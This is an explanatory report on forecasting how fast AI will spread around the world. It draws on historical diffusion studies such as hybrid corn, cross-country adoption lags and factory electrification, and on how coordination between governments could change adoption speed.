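# Forecasting the global spread of AI from past technologies and government coordination

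## What is being forecast and how governments could affect it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually concern when very capable systems will exist. A separate, older line of work, mostly by economists, concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, within or between countries. Applied to advanced AI, it raises the questions of how fast such systems would come into use around the world and whether governments would change that speed by acting together.

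How fast a technology spreads and how much governments can change that speed by acting together are separate questions. A cheap product that its makers want to sell everywhere may spread quickly whatever governments agree. Another technology may spread slowly because firms need years to retrain staff and rearrange their work, which a treaty can't do for them. In both cases, joint action by governments changes little. It matters when it affects the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle that currently sets the pace.

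Researchers disagree about what that obstacle would be for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, describes two camps. One expects rapid diffusion, because highly capable systems could adapt themselves to the organisations that use them and remove obstacles to their own adoption, while commercial and geopolitical rivalry pushes everyone to adopt. The other expects regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and missing infrastructure to delay adoption however capable the systems are. Governments can align approval and liability rules with one another, but they have much less influence over how a company reorganises itself, so even forecasters who are sure that diffusion will be slow need to say which obstacle is causing the delay.

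### Four events that are easy to confuse

"The arrival of AI" can refer to any of these:

1. A capability exists. Some system can do the task, perhaps only inside the company that built it.
2. A product with that capability is available in a given country. This is deployment.
3. People and firms in that country use it.
4. Producers there reorganise their work around it.

Other writers divide the sequence slightly differently. Sarma and colleagues use three stages: capability, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt and the wider social process of diffusion. A question about countries also needs to include availability as a separate event, since a product can be on sale in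 one country and blocked in its neighbour.

These events can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because different framings of the same definition can move answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, a computer scientist who expects human-level systems by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

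Many people can also use a technology without much reorganisation around it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that roughly 40% of American adults used generative AI in its first years, but that they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A forecast based on the number of users would therefore be very different from one based on hours of use.

Which event matters most depends on the forecast's purpose. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so policy should focus on deployment. Sarma and colleagues accept this for labour and education policy, where effects build up slowly enough to observe. They disagree on security because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it.

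### Terms for the technology and its spread

Economists call technologies such as steam power and the electric motor general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) identifies three features they share: many sectors use them, they have room to keep improving, and they make research more productive in the sectors that use them.

Transformative AI is a stronger notion. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers made this measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition depends on effects, nobody can be certain that a system is transformative until producers somewhere have reorganised around it. In practice, the forecast therefore concerns systems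 that could have such effects if enough people used them.

Two measures describe how a technology spreads between countries. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived. A country can have a short lag and low intensity, as when a few offices in the capital buy computers early but hardly anyone else does. Differences in intensity can also be expressed in years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) note in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, that Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of personal computers per person in 1994. By that measure, Vietnam was 14 years behind, regardless of when its first computer arrived.

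### The logistic curve and hybrid corn

Adoption within a country or region often follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here y(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. b sets how steeply the curve climbs, and a shifts it earlier or later. Growth at any moment equals b × y × (1 − y/K), so it depends on how many have adopted and how much room remains below the ceiling. Adoption grows fastest at half the ceiling, when t = −a/b. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years.

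The economist Zvi Griliches brought this curve into the study of technology with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), in which he fitted a logistic to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in 31 US states. Hybrid seed comes from a controlled crossing of inbred parent lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the varieties farmers had been growing. Griliches defined each state's origin, or start, as the year its hybrid share reached 10% of its ceiling. The table shows four states whose curves differed widely, with the last column calculated from b.

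| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | b | Ceiling K | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 95% | 12.2 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

New York started only three years after Iowa, but its climb took almost three times as long. An early start therefore does not guarantee quick adoption.

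Alabama adopted hybrid corn later than Iowa mainly because suitable hybrids became available there later, rather than because its farmers were reluctant. On the fitted curves, Alabama reached half its ceiling about 14 years after Iowa reached half of its own, and about 12 of those years separated the origins of the two curves. Griliches stressed the difference between a lag in availability and a lag in acceptance. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding that breeders had to apply separately for each locality, and farmers in the South had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s.

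Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that seed companies first sold hybrid seed in the areas with the densest market. Hybrids also moved north faster than south, partly because public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began breeding early, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. Once seed was on sale, profit accounted for much of the difference in how quickly farmers adopted it. The same percentage gain in yield meant more bushels on good land than on poor land, and farmers on good land switched sooner. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-examined the importance of profitability with newer data and better estimating techniques.

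Governments helped develop hybrid maize. In 1925 the US Department of Agriculture and the research stations of the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region of the Midwest, began a federally funded joint breeding programme. It coordinated the stations' work and let them exchange breeding material freely. Griliches considered the programme very important, though he did not estimate how much later hybrids would have come without it. The programme also coordinated public bodies within one country, which is easier than coordinating sovereign states.

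The formula has no term for policy. Griliches later described time in his curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises over time without the model explaining why. A government can affect the curve only by changing a, b or K, none of which is fixed. Griliches expected the ceiling, K, to change as breeders produced better hybrids, and a forecaster working from the first half of a curve does not yet know where it will level off.

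### Acting together and acting alone

Governments coordinate when they adjust their policies to one another, through treaties, common standards, joint funding or agreed restrictions. A government acts unilaterally when it takes a measure without the agreement of others, however large the effect. For example, a country that makes most of the world's supply of some component would be acting unilaterally if it stopped exporting it, even though every importer would be affected.

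Some cases are weak examples of coordination. Bhavsar (2026) reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration on AI in New Delhi that February. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) later reported a total of 91 countries and international organisations. In the official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible. They also "took note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, according to the public broadcaster News On AIR (2026). The shared aim is faster and wider adoption, but recognising it does not oblige any government to change a policy, and only policy changes could change the adoption curve.

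Governments acting together could do so through five channels.

**Technical standards.** When countries agree on one specification, a product built for one market works in the others, and makers can spread their costs over more buyers. A common standard also helps the makers of a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it plan what to develop. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed that when these two groups deal only at arm's length, both innovate "too little, too late", and neither can easily foresee what the other will develop. But governments may spend years negotiating a standard, or choose a bad one.

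**Trade in inputs.** Few countries make the advanced chips that AI runs on, and many have too few data centres. An agreement to keep trade in chips and computing services open shortens the adoption lag in countries that cannot supply themselves. It does little for a country that mainly lacks electricity or trained staff.

**Shared approval rules.** If regulators accept one another's tests, a developer goes through one procedure instead of twenty. Products then reach small markets that would not have justified a separate application. But if the common rule is as strict as the strictest member wants, products reach the more permissive countries later than they would have without it.

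**Joint funding.** Governments can jointly fund work that benefits all of them but that no single buyer would finance, as American agricultural experiment stations did with inbred lines of corn. For AI, this might mean shared computing centres or versions of a system for languages with few paying customers. This funding can make adoption start earlier, and it can raise the ceiling on adoption in places where users could not otherwise afford the product.

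**Agreed limits.** Governments may jointly ban a use, cap the supply of an input or attach conditions to its sale. These limits delay a technology's arrival or lower its maximum level of adoption, often intentionally.

Agreed limits therefore usually slow adoption, while the other four channels usually speed it up. But limits can also make trade possible, since a supplier that fears misuse may be willing to export only once buyers have accepted controls.

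### Expected adoption time

A forecaster does not know which of these policies governments will choose. The expected adoption time is therefore an average over scenarios:

E[T] = Σ p(s) × E[T | s]

T is the time until adoption reaches a stated level, p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and E[T | s] is the expected value of T if s occurs.

In an invented example, T is the number of years until half the firms in a country use a system. T is 8 if governments cooperate to open markets, 12 if each sets its own policy and 25 if they agree on strict limits. With probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, the expected value of T is 1.6 + 8.4 + 2.5 = 12.5 years. This is close to the 12 years without coordination because the two kinds of coordination have large but opposite effects, which nearly cancel out in the average. If the probability of strict limits rises to 20% and that of separate policies falls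 to 60%, the expected value becomes 13.8 years.

Coordination affects expected speed only if it changes the conditional times. If T were 12 years in every scenario, for example, the probabilities would make no difference. Where coordination does change the times, a forecast needs to estimate the size of the effect and how likely governments are to coordinate, and for what purpose. Sarma and colleagues similarly ask forecasters to show how their projections change under different diplomatic and investment scenarios. They argue that policymakers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability what their own decisions would change.

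Estimating the conditional times from past cases is risky because governments may choose to cooperate on technologies that were going to spread quickly anyway. Comparing coordinated with uncoordinated technologies would then overstate how much agreements speed up adoption. If there is any chance that a country never adopts the technology, for example because of a permanent ban, T has no finite average, and the forecaster has to give a median or the probability of adoption by a certain year.

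## How long two centuries of technologies took to reach countries

Few countries recorded when they got their first tractor or telegraph, so economists have estimated the dates from statistics on how much of each technology a country used. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink and colleagues added wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network, and found an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies, also in 139 countries.

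### Estimating the year of arrival

All three studies draw on a dataset called CHAT (Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology), which holds annual figures such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of computers in a country. On a logarithmic scale, the curves for any one technology look much alike. They rise steeply at first and then flatten. Each country's curve resembles a common curve that someone has moved sideways and up or down. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, a handbook chapter, give the simplest version of the equation:

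y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

- y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in the country in year t.
- τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. A larger D moves the curve to the right.
- β₁ moves the curve up or down. It differs by country and technology, and it mostly reflects intensity of use.
- β₂ is a steady long-run trend.
- β₃ sets how strongly the curve bends.

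β₂ and β₃ are the same in every country for a given technology. A country's history with that technology therefore comes down to two numbers, D and β₁.

Vietnam's 14-year gap behind the United States in personal computers shows why it is necessary to measure both when a technology arrives and how much of it a country uses. If computers arrived in Vietnam 14 years late and then spread as they had in the United States, the gap would be 14 years at every level of use. But a 14-year gap could also appear if computers arrived in both countries at the same time and Vietnam used fewer of them.

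In that case the gap would grow. Suppose β₂ is zero, β₃ is 1 and one country uses half as much as the leader at every point after arrival. Its level after 10 years equals the leader's after 5, so it is 5 years behind. After 40 years it is 20 years behind. A single comparison cannot distinguish late arrival from low intensity, so the method requires the whole curve.

The estimate of D comes from the bend in the curve. The slope in any year is β₂ + β₃/(t − τ − D), where t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The second term adds β₃/5 to annual growth five years after arrival, but only β₃/50 after fifty years. A country whose curve is still steep must therefore have received the technology recently.

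The working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), illustrates this with steam and motor ships, using an American patent of 1788 to date their invention. The estimated years of arrival are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These years best fit each country's later pattern of use, and they may differ from the year the first steamship was registered there. The fit is poor for Japan because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

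The full equation adjusts for national income because richer countries buy more of most things and their higher wages raise the cost of producing with any technology. Comin and Hobijn estimated β₂ and β₃ from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and applied them to every other country. In the 2017 version of the later paper, Comin and Mestieri used data from the United States, Britain and France instead. They also tested the assumption that the curve bends equally everywhere and could not reject it in 94% of cases. This is modest support, because short and noisy series rarely allow such a rejection.

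This curve differs from the logistic that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. He measured a share of land, which cannot exceed 100%. Cars per person and electricity per person have no such limit, because existing users can always use more. When Comin and other colleagues tried the logistic on 3,921 combinations of country and technology, it fitted badly in 53% of them, according to the handbook chapter. A forecaster predicting the amount of AI in use, rather than the share of firms with any AI, may therefore have no ceiling to estimate.

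### The averages and the spread around them

| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average lag | Estimates kept | Intensity of use relative to rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years | 65% (2008 version) | not reported |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years | 65% | 47% |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 | 139 | 41 years | 57% | 53% |

The three studies share most of their data, and Fink and colleagues copied the method of Comin and Mestieri, so an error in the method would appear in all three averages. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

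Few lags are also close to the average. In the sample of Fink and colleagues, the standard deviation is 35 years, nearly as large as the average. A tenth of the estimated lags are 7 years or less, and a tenth are 81 years or more. Average lags for single technologies range from 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships. For ships alone, the lag was 32 years or less in the fastest tenth of countries and 180 years or more in the slowest tenth.

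How long a technology takes to reach a country depends more on the technology than on the country. Differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, compared with 28% for differences between countries. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of Technology Diffusion Speed in Countries*, reached a similar conclusion with another dataset. They measured how fast use grew within a country after a technology had arrived, and found that small, cheap, standardised and short-lived products spread fastest. But no combination of technological and national traits they tried explained more than 32% of the differences in speed. Knowing what kind of technology AI is would therefore narrow a forecast of its spread but still leave a wide range.

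The order in which countries adopt a technology is easier to predict than the timing. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compared about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that a country's rank in the use of one technology is a good guide to its rank in others. Forecasters can therefore make a fair guess at which countries will be among the first to use AI widely, even if they cannot say when that will happen.

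Countries' ranks in adoption speed do change over decades, though. Comin and Hobijn describe Japan as far behind Western countries before the Meiji restoration of the 1860s, with a lag for steamships comparable to those in Latin America. But Japan adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century faster than the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as fast as OECD members. Latin America went from faster than average to slower.

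### Lags converged while intensity of use diverged

Adoption lags have shrunk most in the countries where they were longest. Comin and Mestieri compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. Their fitted trend gives a lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820. For one invented in 1983, the lag is about 11 years in Western countries and 14 elsewhere.

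Intensity of use went in the opposite direction. Once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it at 47% of the Western level on average. The fitted trend falls from about 55% for a technology from 1820 to about 24% for one from 1983. The decline holds under several changes to the method, though it is about a quarter weaker without the adjustment linking intensity to the timing of arrival. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fitted the data better than a single drop around 1860.

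Comin and Mestieri compared the levels of use at which countries would eventually settle, and found wider gaps for newer technologies than for older ones. The 2006 study tracked each technology over time, and found that countries' levels of use moved closer together by about 4% a year, as late starters reached the stage when use grows fastest. Both findings can be true, because countries can catch up on telephones even if the eventual gap is larger for computers.

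Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of this widening. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. The simulation assumes that 25 technologies can represent all the others, but it suggests that late arrival did much less than low intensity to keep poor countries poor in the twentieth century. If a technology counts as transformative only through its effects, the date it arrives in a country could be a poor guide to when it transforms that country.

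Fink and colleagues found signs that the divergence has ended. In their full sample, developing economies use technologies at 53% of the advanced-economy level. The figure is 110% for second-generation (2G) mobile networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. In their abstract, they describe this as convergence for technologies invented after 2000, but the group in their regressions starts in 1990 and contains only these three networks.

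The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because the data for the three networks count the people who live within reach of a signal, not how many of them own a phone or what they do with it. For technologies that the same study measures through equipment or users, it estimates that developing economies are at only about 43% of the advanced level for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers. Those series come from the older dataset and may miss recent catching up. Still, the apparent reversal coincides with a change in what the data measure, so it would be risky to assume that because 4G signals reach both poor and rich countries, both will use AI as intensively.

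### Whether lags have really fallen so far

Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their results. Their sample includes only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G, which had average lags of 7 and 2 years. Weighting each technology's average by its number of countries gives a lag of about 55 years for inventions before 1950, 17 years for all those since, and 5 years for 3G and 4G. The 15-year figure therefore looks closer to an average for everything invented since 1950.

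Lags also varied within that later group. Solar power took 56 years on average and electric cars 37, while the internet took 6. Some of this difference comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but they date each mobile generation from its first commercial service. The lag for solar power therefore includes years of development that the lag for 4G leaves out. A forecast for AI would depend just as much on whether it counts from a research result or a product launch.

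#### The short record for recent inventions

A bigger difficulty is that the data cover too few years to show long lags for recent technologies. The network data end in 2023, 22 years after the launch of 3G and 14 years after that of 4G, so a lag of 40 years cannot yet appear for either. Countries that have not yet received a technology have no curve to fit, so they drop out of the average lag instead of raising it.

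A short record can make a technology seem to have spread faster than it did, because it leaves out countries that have not yet received it. Suppose a technology reaches countries at an even pace over 60 years. After two centuries, the average measured lag is 30 years. After only 20 years, a third of countries have the technology, and their average lag is 10 years. This bias would be small if nearly every country had already received the technology, but Fink and colleagues have usable 4G estimates for only 32 of 139 countries.

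The same problem affects Fink and colleagues' finding that the decline in lags has accelerated. They found that lags fell by 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% among those invented after. The second figure is based on 2G, 3G and 4G. Each generation has a shorter record than the one before, which would make lags appear to fall even if nothing else changed. Fink and colleagues also urge caution about comparing rich and poor countries after 1990, because only 12 of the observations come from advanced economies.

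The estimated lags also depend on when the data begin. The logarithm in the equation is defined only for years after arrival, so the estimated arrival cannot be later than the first year in a country's series. The series for electric cars begins in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the estimated lag across 21 countries averages 37 years, with a standard deviation of one year. The 2G data begin nine years after the first service, and the median lag is nine years; for 4G, both figures are three years. The estimate for electric cars may reflect when officials started counting them as much as when they arrived, although they did go on general sale in many countries around 2010.

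#### How the authors handle doubtful estimates

All three studies discard implausible or imprecise estimates. An estimate is implausible if it puts a technology's arrival well before its invention, typically by more than ten years. It is imprecise if its statistical uncertainty is too large. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278 estimates. They attribute the implausible ones to noisy data, to series that begin long after the technology arrived, and to countries where use sped up when the model predicts a slowdown, as happened in parts of Africa after decolonisation or civil war. Including the imprecise estimates made little difference to their results.

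Fink and colleagues discarded more estimates, and the share they discarded varied widely by technology. They kept 23 of 110 estimates for 2G and 20 of 117 for fertiliser, but 63 of 64 for personal computers. The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict, because their precision test may remove some fast adopters as well as slow ones. The test requires a lag to be statistically distinguishable from zero, which is harder to show for a lag of two years than for one of forty.

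Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that poor countries often lack usable data for older technologies, which tended to reach them very late. The averages for those countries are therefore probably too low. This bias makes old lags look shorter and hides part of the historical decline, so it works against the problem of short records. None of the three studies assigns a lag to countries that a technology has not reached. Comin and Mestieri's robustness checks concern the shape of the curve, the effect of income and the replacement of old technologies by new ones, so they would not reveal the missing late adopters.

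Comin and Hobijn's best answer to the doubt about recent inventions is that lags began shrinking long ago. They found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries with a lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and that this slope was almost the same before and after 1950. The evidence from before 1950 is fairly safe. In the estimates of Fink and colleagues, lags fall from nearly 120 years for spinning machinery and steamships to 49 for electricity, 39 for cars and 28 for passenger aviation. All of these have existed for more than a century, long enough for very late arrivals to show up. The slope after 1950 is more doubtful because newer technologies have shorter records. The trend also cannot continue forever, as Comin and Hobijn note, since a lag that shrank by 4.3 years each decade would eventually fall below zero.

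The study by Greene and colleagues is only partly reassuring, because its dataset may also be missing slow recent technologies. They estimate that adoption took a median of 44 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling for the oldest technology in their data, first sold in 1743, and 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011. But they could use only 1,750 of 5,990 national series after checking how well the curves fitted. Adoption of a product first sold in 2011 cannot yet have been rising for 44 years, and if it is rising slowly, there is little sign of where it will level off.

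A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that lags fell from about a century to a few decades between the first industrial machines and the early twentieth century. They have probably fallen further since then, especially for digital products. The averages of under ten years for the newest technologies are less reliable, because they include only the countries that received those technologies early enough to enter the data.

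### What the models leave out about governments

None of the models in these studies has a variable for coordination between governments. Comin and Mestieri represent obstacles as taxes on labour and on the goods that carry a technology, and as barriers that limit the number of its users. They mention interest groups that capture a country's political system to restrict a technology. Comin and Hobijn use a cost of adoption that differs between countries. In an earlier version (2006), they attributed lags largely to low education and a lack of trade openness. They treated openness as a characteristic of each country, although trade agreements can change it. Greene and colleagues likewise discuss regulations, tariffs, bans and incentives as features of the national setting.

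The data include any effect of government coordination but don't separate it from other causes. If all governments agreed to speed up or restrict a technology, the agreement would change the technology's average lag or the shape of its common curve, and its effect would look like a property of the technology. If only some governments joined, its effect would appear in the individual estimates for their countries, indistinguishable from the effects of good roads or cheap credit. For example, the short lag for 2G includes whatever the common European standard contributed.

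The choice of technologies also limits the evidence. Comin and Mestieri selected those with data from many rich and poor countries, which favours inventions that succeeded. Their largest sample, of 31 technologies, includes neither nuclear power nor genetically modified crops, so the averages are a poor guide to how long adoption takes when governments jointly control a technology or disagree over whether to allow it.

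## Electric power in factories and the cost of reorganising work

The cross-country estimates date a technology's arrival but do not explain what delays its effects afterwards. Economic historians have studied that delay closely in American factories, where the change from steam to electric power took more than four decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economist Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Writers on AI have since used his argument.

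### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. The figures in the table come from Devine's 1982 research memorandum, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Power capacity here means the horsepower available to drive machines.

| Year | Electric motors, share of power capacity | Steam engines, share of power capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
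|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electric motors grew from 5% to 53% of factory power capacity, and output per hour rose by 28%. In the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%. Most of the gain therefore came after factories had bought many motors.

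Devine (1983) explained the gap in *From Shafts to Wires* by tracing how power moved through a factory. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that hung from the ceiling. Belts carried power from this shaft to shorter ones and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. Other belts ran through holes in the floors to the upper storeys. All the shafting turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

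At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the machines stayed where they were. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of a steam engine's power, and a motor had to turn the same shafts. In plants that needed a lot of power, a large steam engine was often still cheaper.

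During the 1890s some factories began giving each workshop its own motor and a short shaft, which engineers called group drive. A workshop could now run at night without turning the shafts in the rest of the building, and the factory typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

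The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. The motors for a set of machines often had five to seven times the total capacity of a single motor driving them as a group, because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But the factory no longer needed shafts, so managers could place machines in the order of the work and materials travelled a shorter distance. Cranes could move overhead where belts had been. The roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting, and a new factory could be a light building on one floor.

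In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had electrified. Many said they had raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These were their own estimates, and disappointed firms may have been less eager to report. But the claimed gain was many times larger than any possible saving on fuel. An owner who fitted motors to the machines in an old building without rearranging them would have got steadier speeds and less friction, but not the better flow of materials.

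Unit drive also raised motors' share of capacity in the table because it required more capacity for the same work. Suppose half of a factory's work runs on a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other half on individual motors with a combined capacity of 500 horsepower. Motors then make up 83% of capacity but do half the work. Some of the rise to 78% by 1929 therefore reflects this extra capacity.

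### Why owners kept their old factories

*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes a passage in which David attributed much of the delay to how unprofitable it was to replace factories that still worked. An invented example shows the reasoning. An old factory costs $100 to run for each batch of goods. A new electric one costs $85 a batch to run, plus $20 a batch to pay for the building and equipment. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so replacing it would raise the cost of a batch from $100 to $105, and the old factory stays open. A firm that has no factory chooses the electric design, because building and running one of the old type would cost $120 a batch instead of $105.

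Both firms know about the technology and can buy it, but only one already owns equipment that works. The speed of the change therefore depends on how quickly old plants wear out and how many new ones firms build. Devine found that utilities had more success selling motor drive to firms with new facilities than to those that already generated their own power. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

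Firms that wanted to rebuild also needed specialists who knew how. David pointed out that architects and electrical engineers had to work out the new design in many kinds of factory and many places before enough of them had experience with it. Machines also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

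David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that electrification gathered momentum only after 1914–17, when the price of power from regional utilities fell substantially in real terms. But they argued that the supply of power alone did not explain the delay. In their account, many firms did not have the chance to build fully electric plants until the strong investment of the 1920s.

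#### Did electricity cause the surge of the 1920s?

David and Wright measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which David and Wright took as a sign of a common cause. They also found that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more.

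The economist Richard Langlois drew a different conclusion from equally broad growth. In his 2023 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he suggested that America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones, might explain the decade better than electrification or the car. His explanation overlaps with electrification, since a country where new firms easily displace old ones will also replace its old factories sooner.

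David and Wright gave as much attention to the end of mass immigration from Europe as to electricity. After immigration fell, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave owners another reason to rebuild their factories. The evidence that reorganisation delayed the gains from electricity is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large those gains were.

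### Electrification outside the United States

Other industrial countries used much less electricity in their factories than the United States. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For much of the period before the Second World War, the American figure was about three times the European one. The other countries were about 15 years behind the United States, reaching roughly its 1907 level in the early 1920s and its 1920 level by the mid-1930s.

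Ristuccia and Solomou attribute the American lead to cheap electricity, made possible by cheap coal and oil. British manufacturers in 1935 paid about 50% more per unit of electricity than American ones. If energy was as small a share of costs in Britain as in the United States, this difference would have added only 1 or 2% to the cost of a typical product, which seems too little to explain a threefold gap. The price difference would matter far more to industries that use electricity for furnaces or chemical processes, which are included in the figures per worker. Labour was also at least twice as expensive relative to electricity in the United States as in the other four countries, so American firms had more to gain from any machine that saved labour.

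Conclusions about how far electric power had spread depend on the measure used. Ristuccia and Solomou dispute a claim by David and Wright (2003), in a later version of their paper, that electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American by the end of the 1930s. They suggest that the two views are compatible if electricity had reached most British factories but was used less intensively there than in American ones.

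Ristuccia and Solomou found no general productivity boost from electrification across the five countries they studied. In 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity use and labour productivity was moderate at best. David's pattern of a long delay followed by a large gain thus fits the United States better than industrial countries in general. David had stressed in *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of his argument, that such transitions are contingent and depend on what came before.

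### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call AI a "normal" technology, as they do electricity and the internet, so the word does not imply small effects. Narayanan's slides on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute set out separate speed limits for invention, product development, early use and adaptation. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes their reasoning at length and tests it against the case for faster change.

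Invention slows when researchers crowd into the same few approaches, which Narayanan calls herding. Developers also lack some of the knowledge needed to train better systems, because companies keep it secret or never write it down. To go beyond existing human knowledge, AI will often need experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and societies restrict how fast these can run.

Product development is difficult because a model can be capable of a task without being reliable enough to sell. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. These examples involve older systems, and better models could relax this limit more easily than the later limits.

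Early use depends on how quickly people learn what a product is good for. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, buyers also wait for a record of safe use, which only earlier users can supply. Adaptation takes longer, because firms have to change their structure and business models, and governments may have to change laws. Narayanan compares this adaptation to the electrification of factories.

Narayanan uses radiology as an example of slow change in a profession. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections instead show the profession growing for decades, and that this does not seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. A job may involve more than the tasks someone can list and test.

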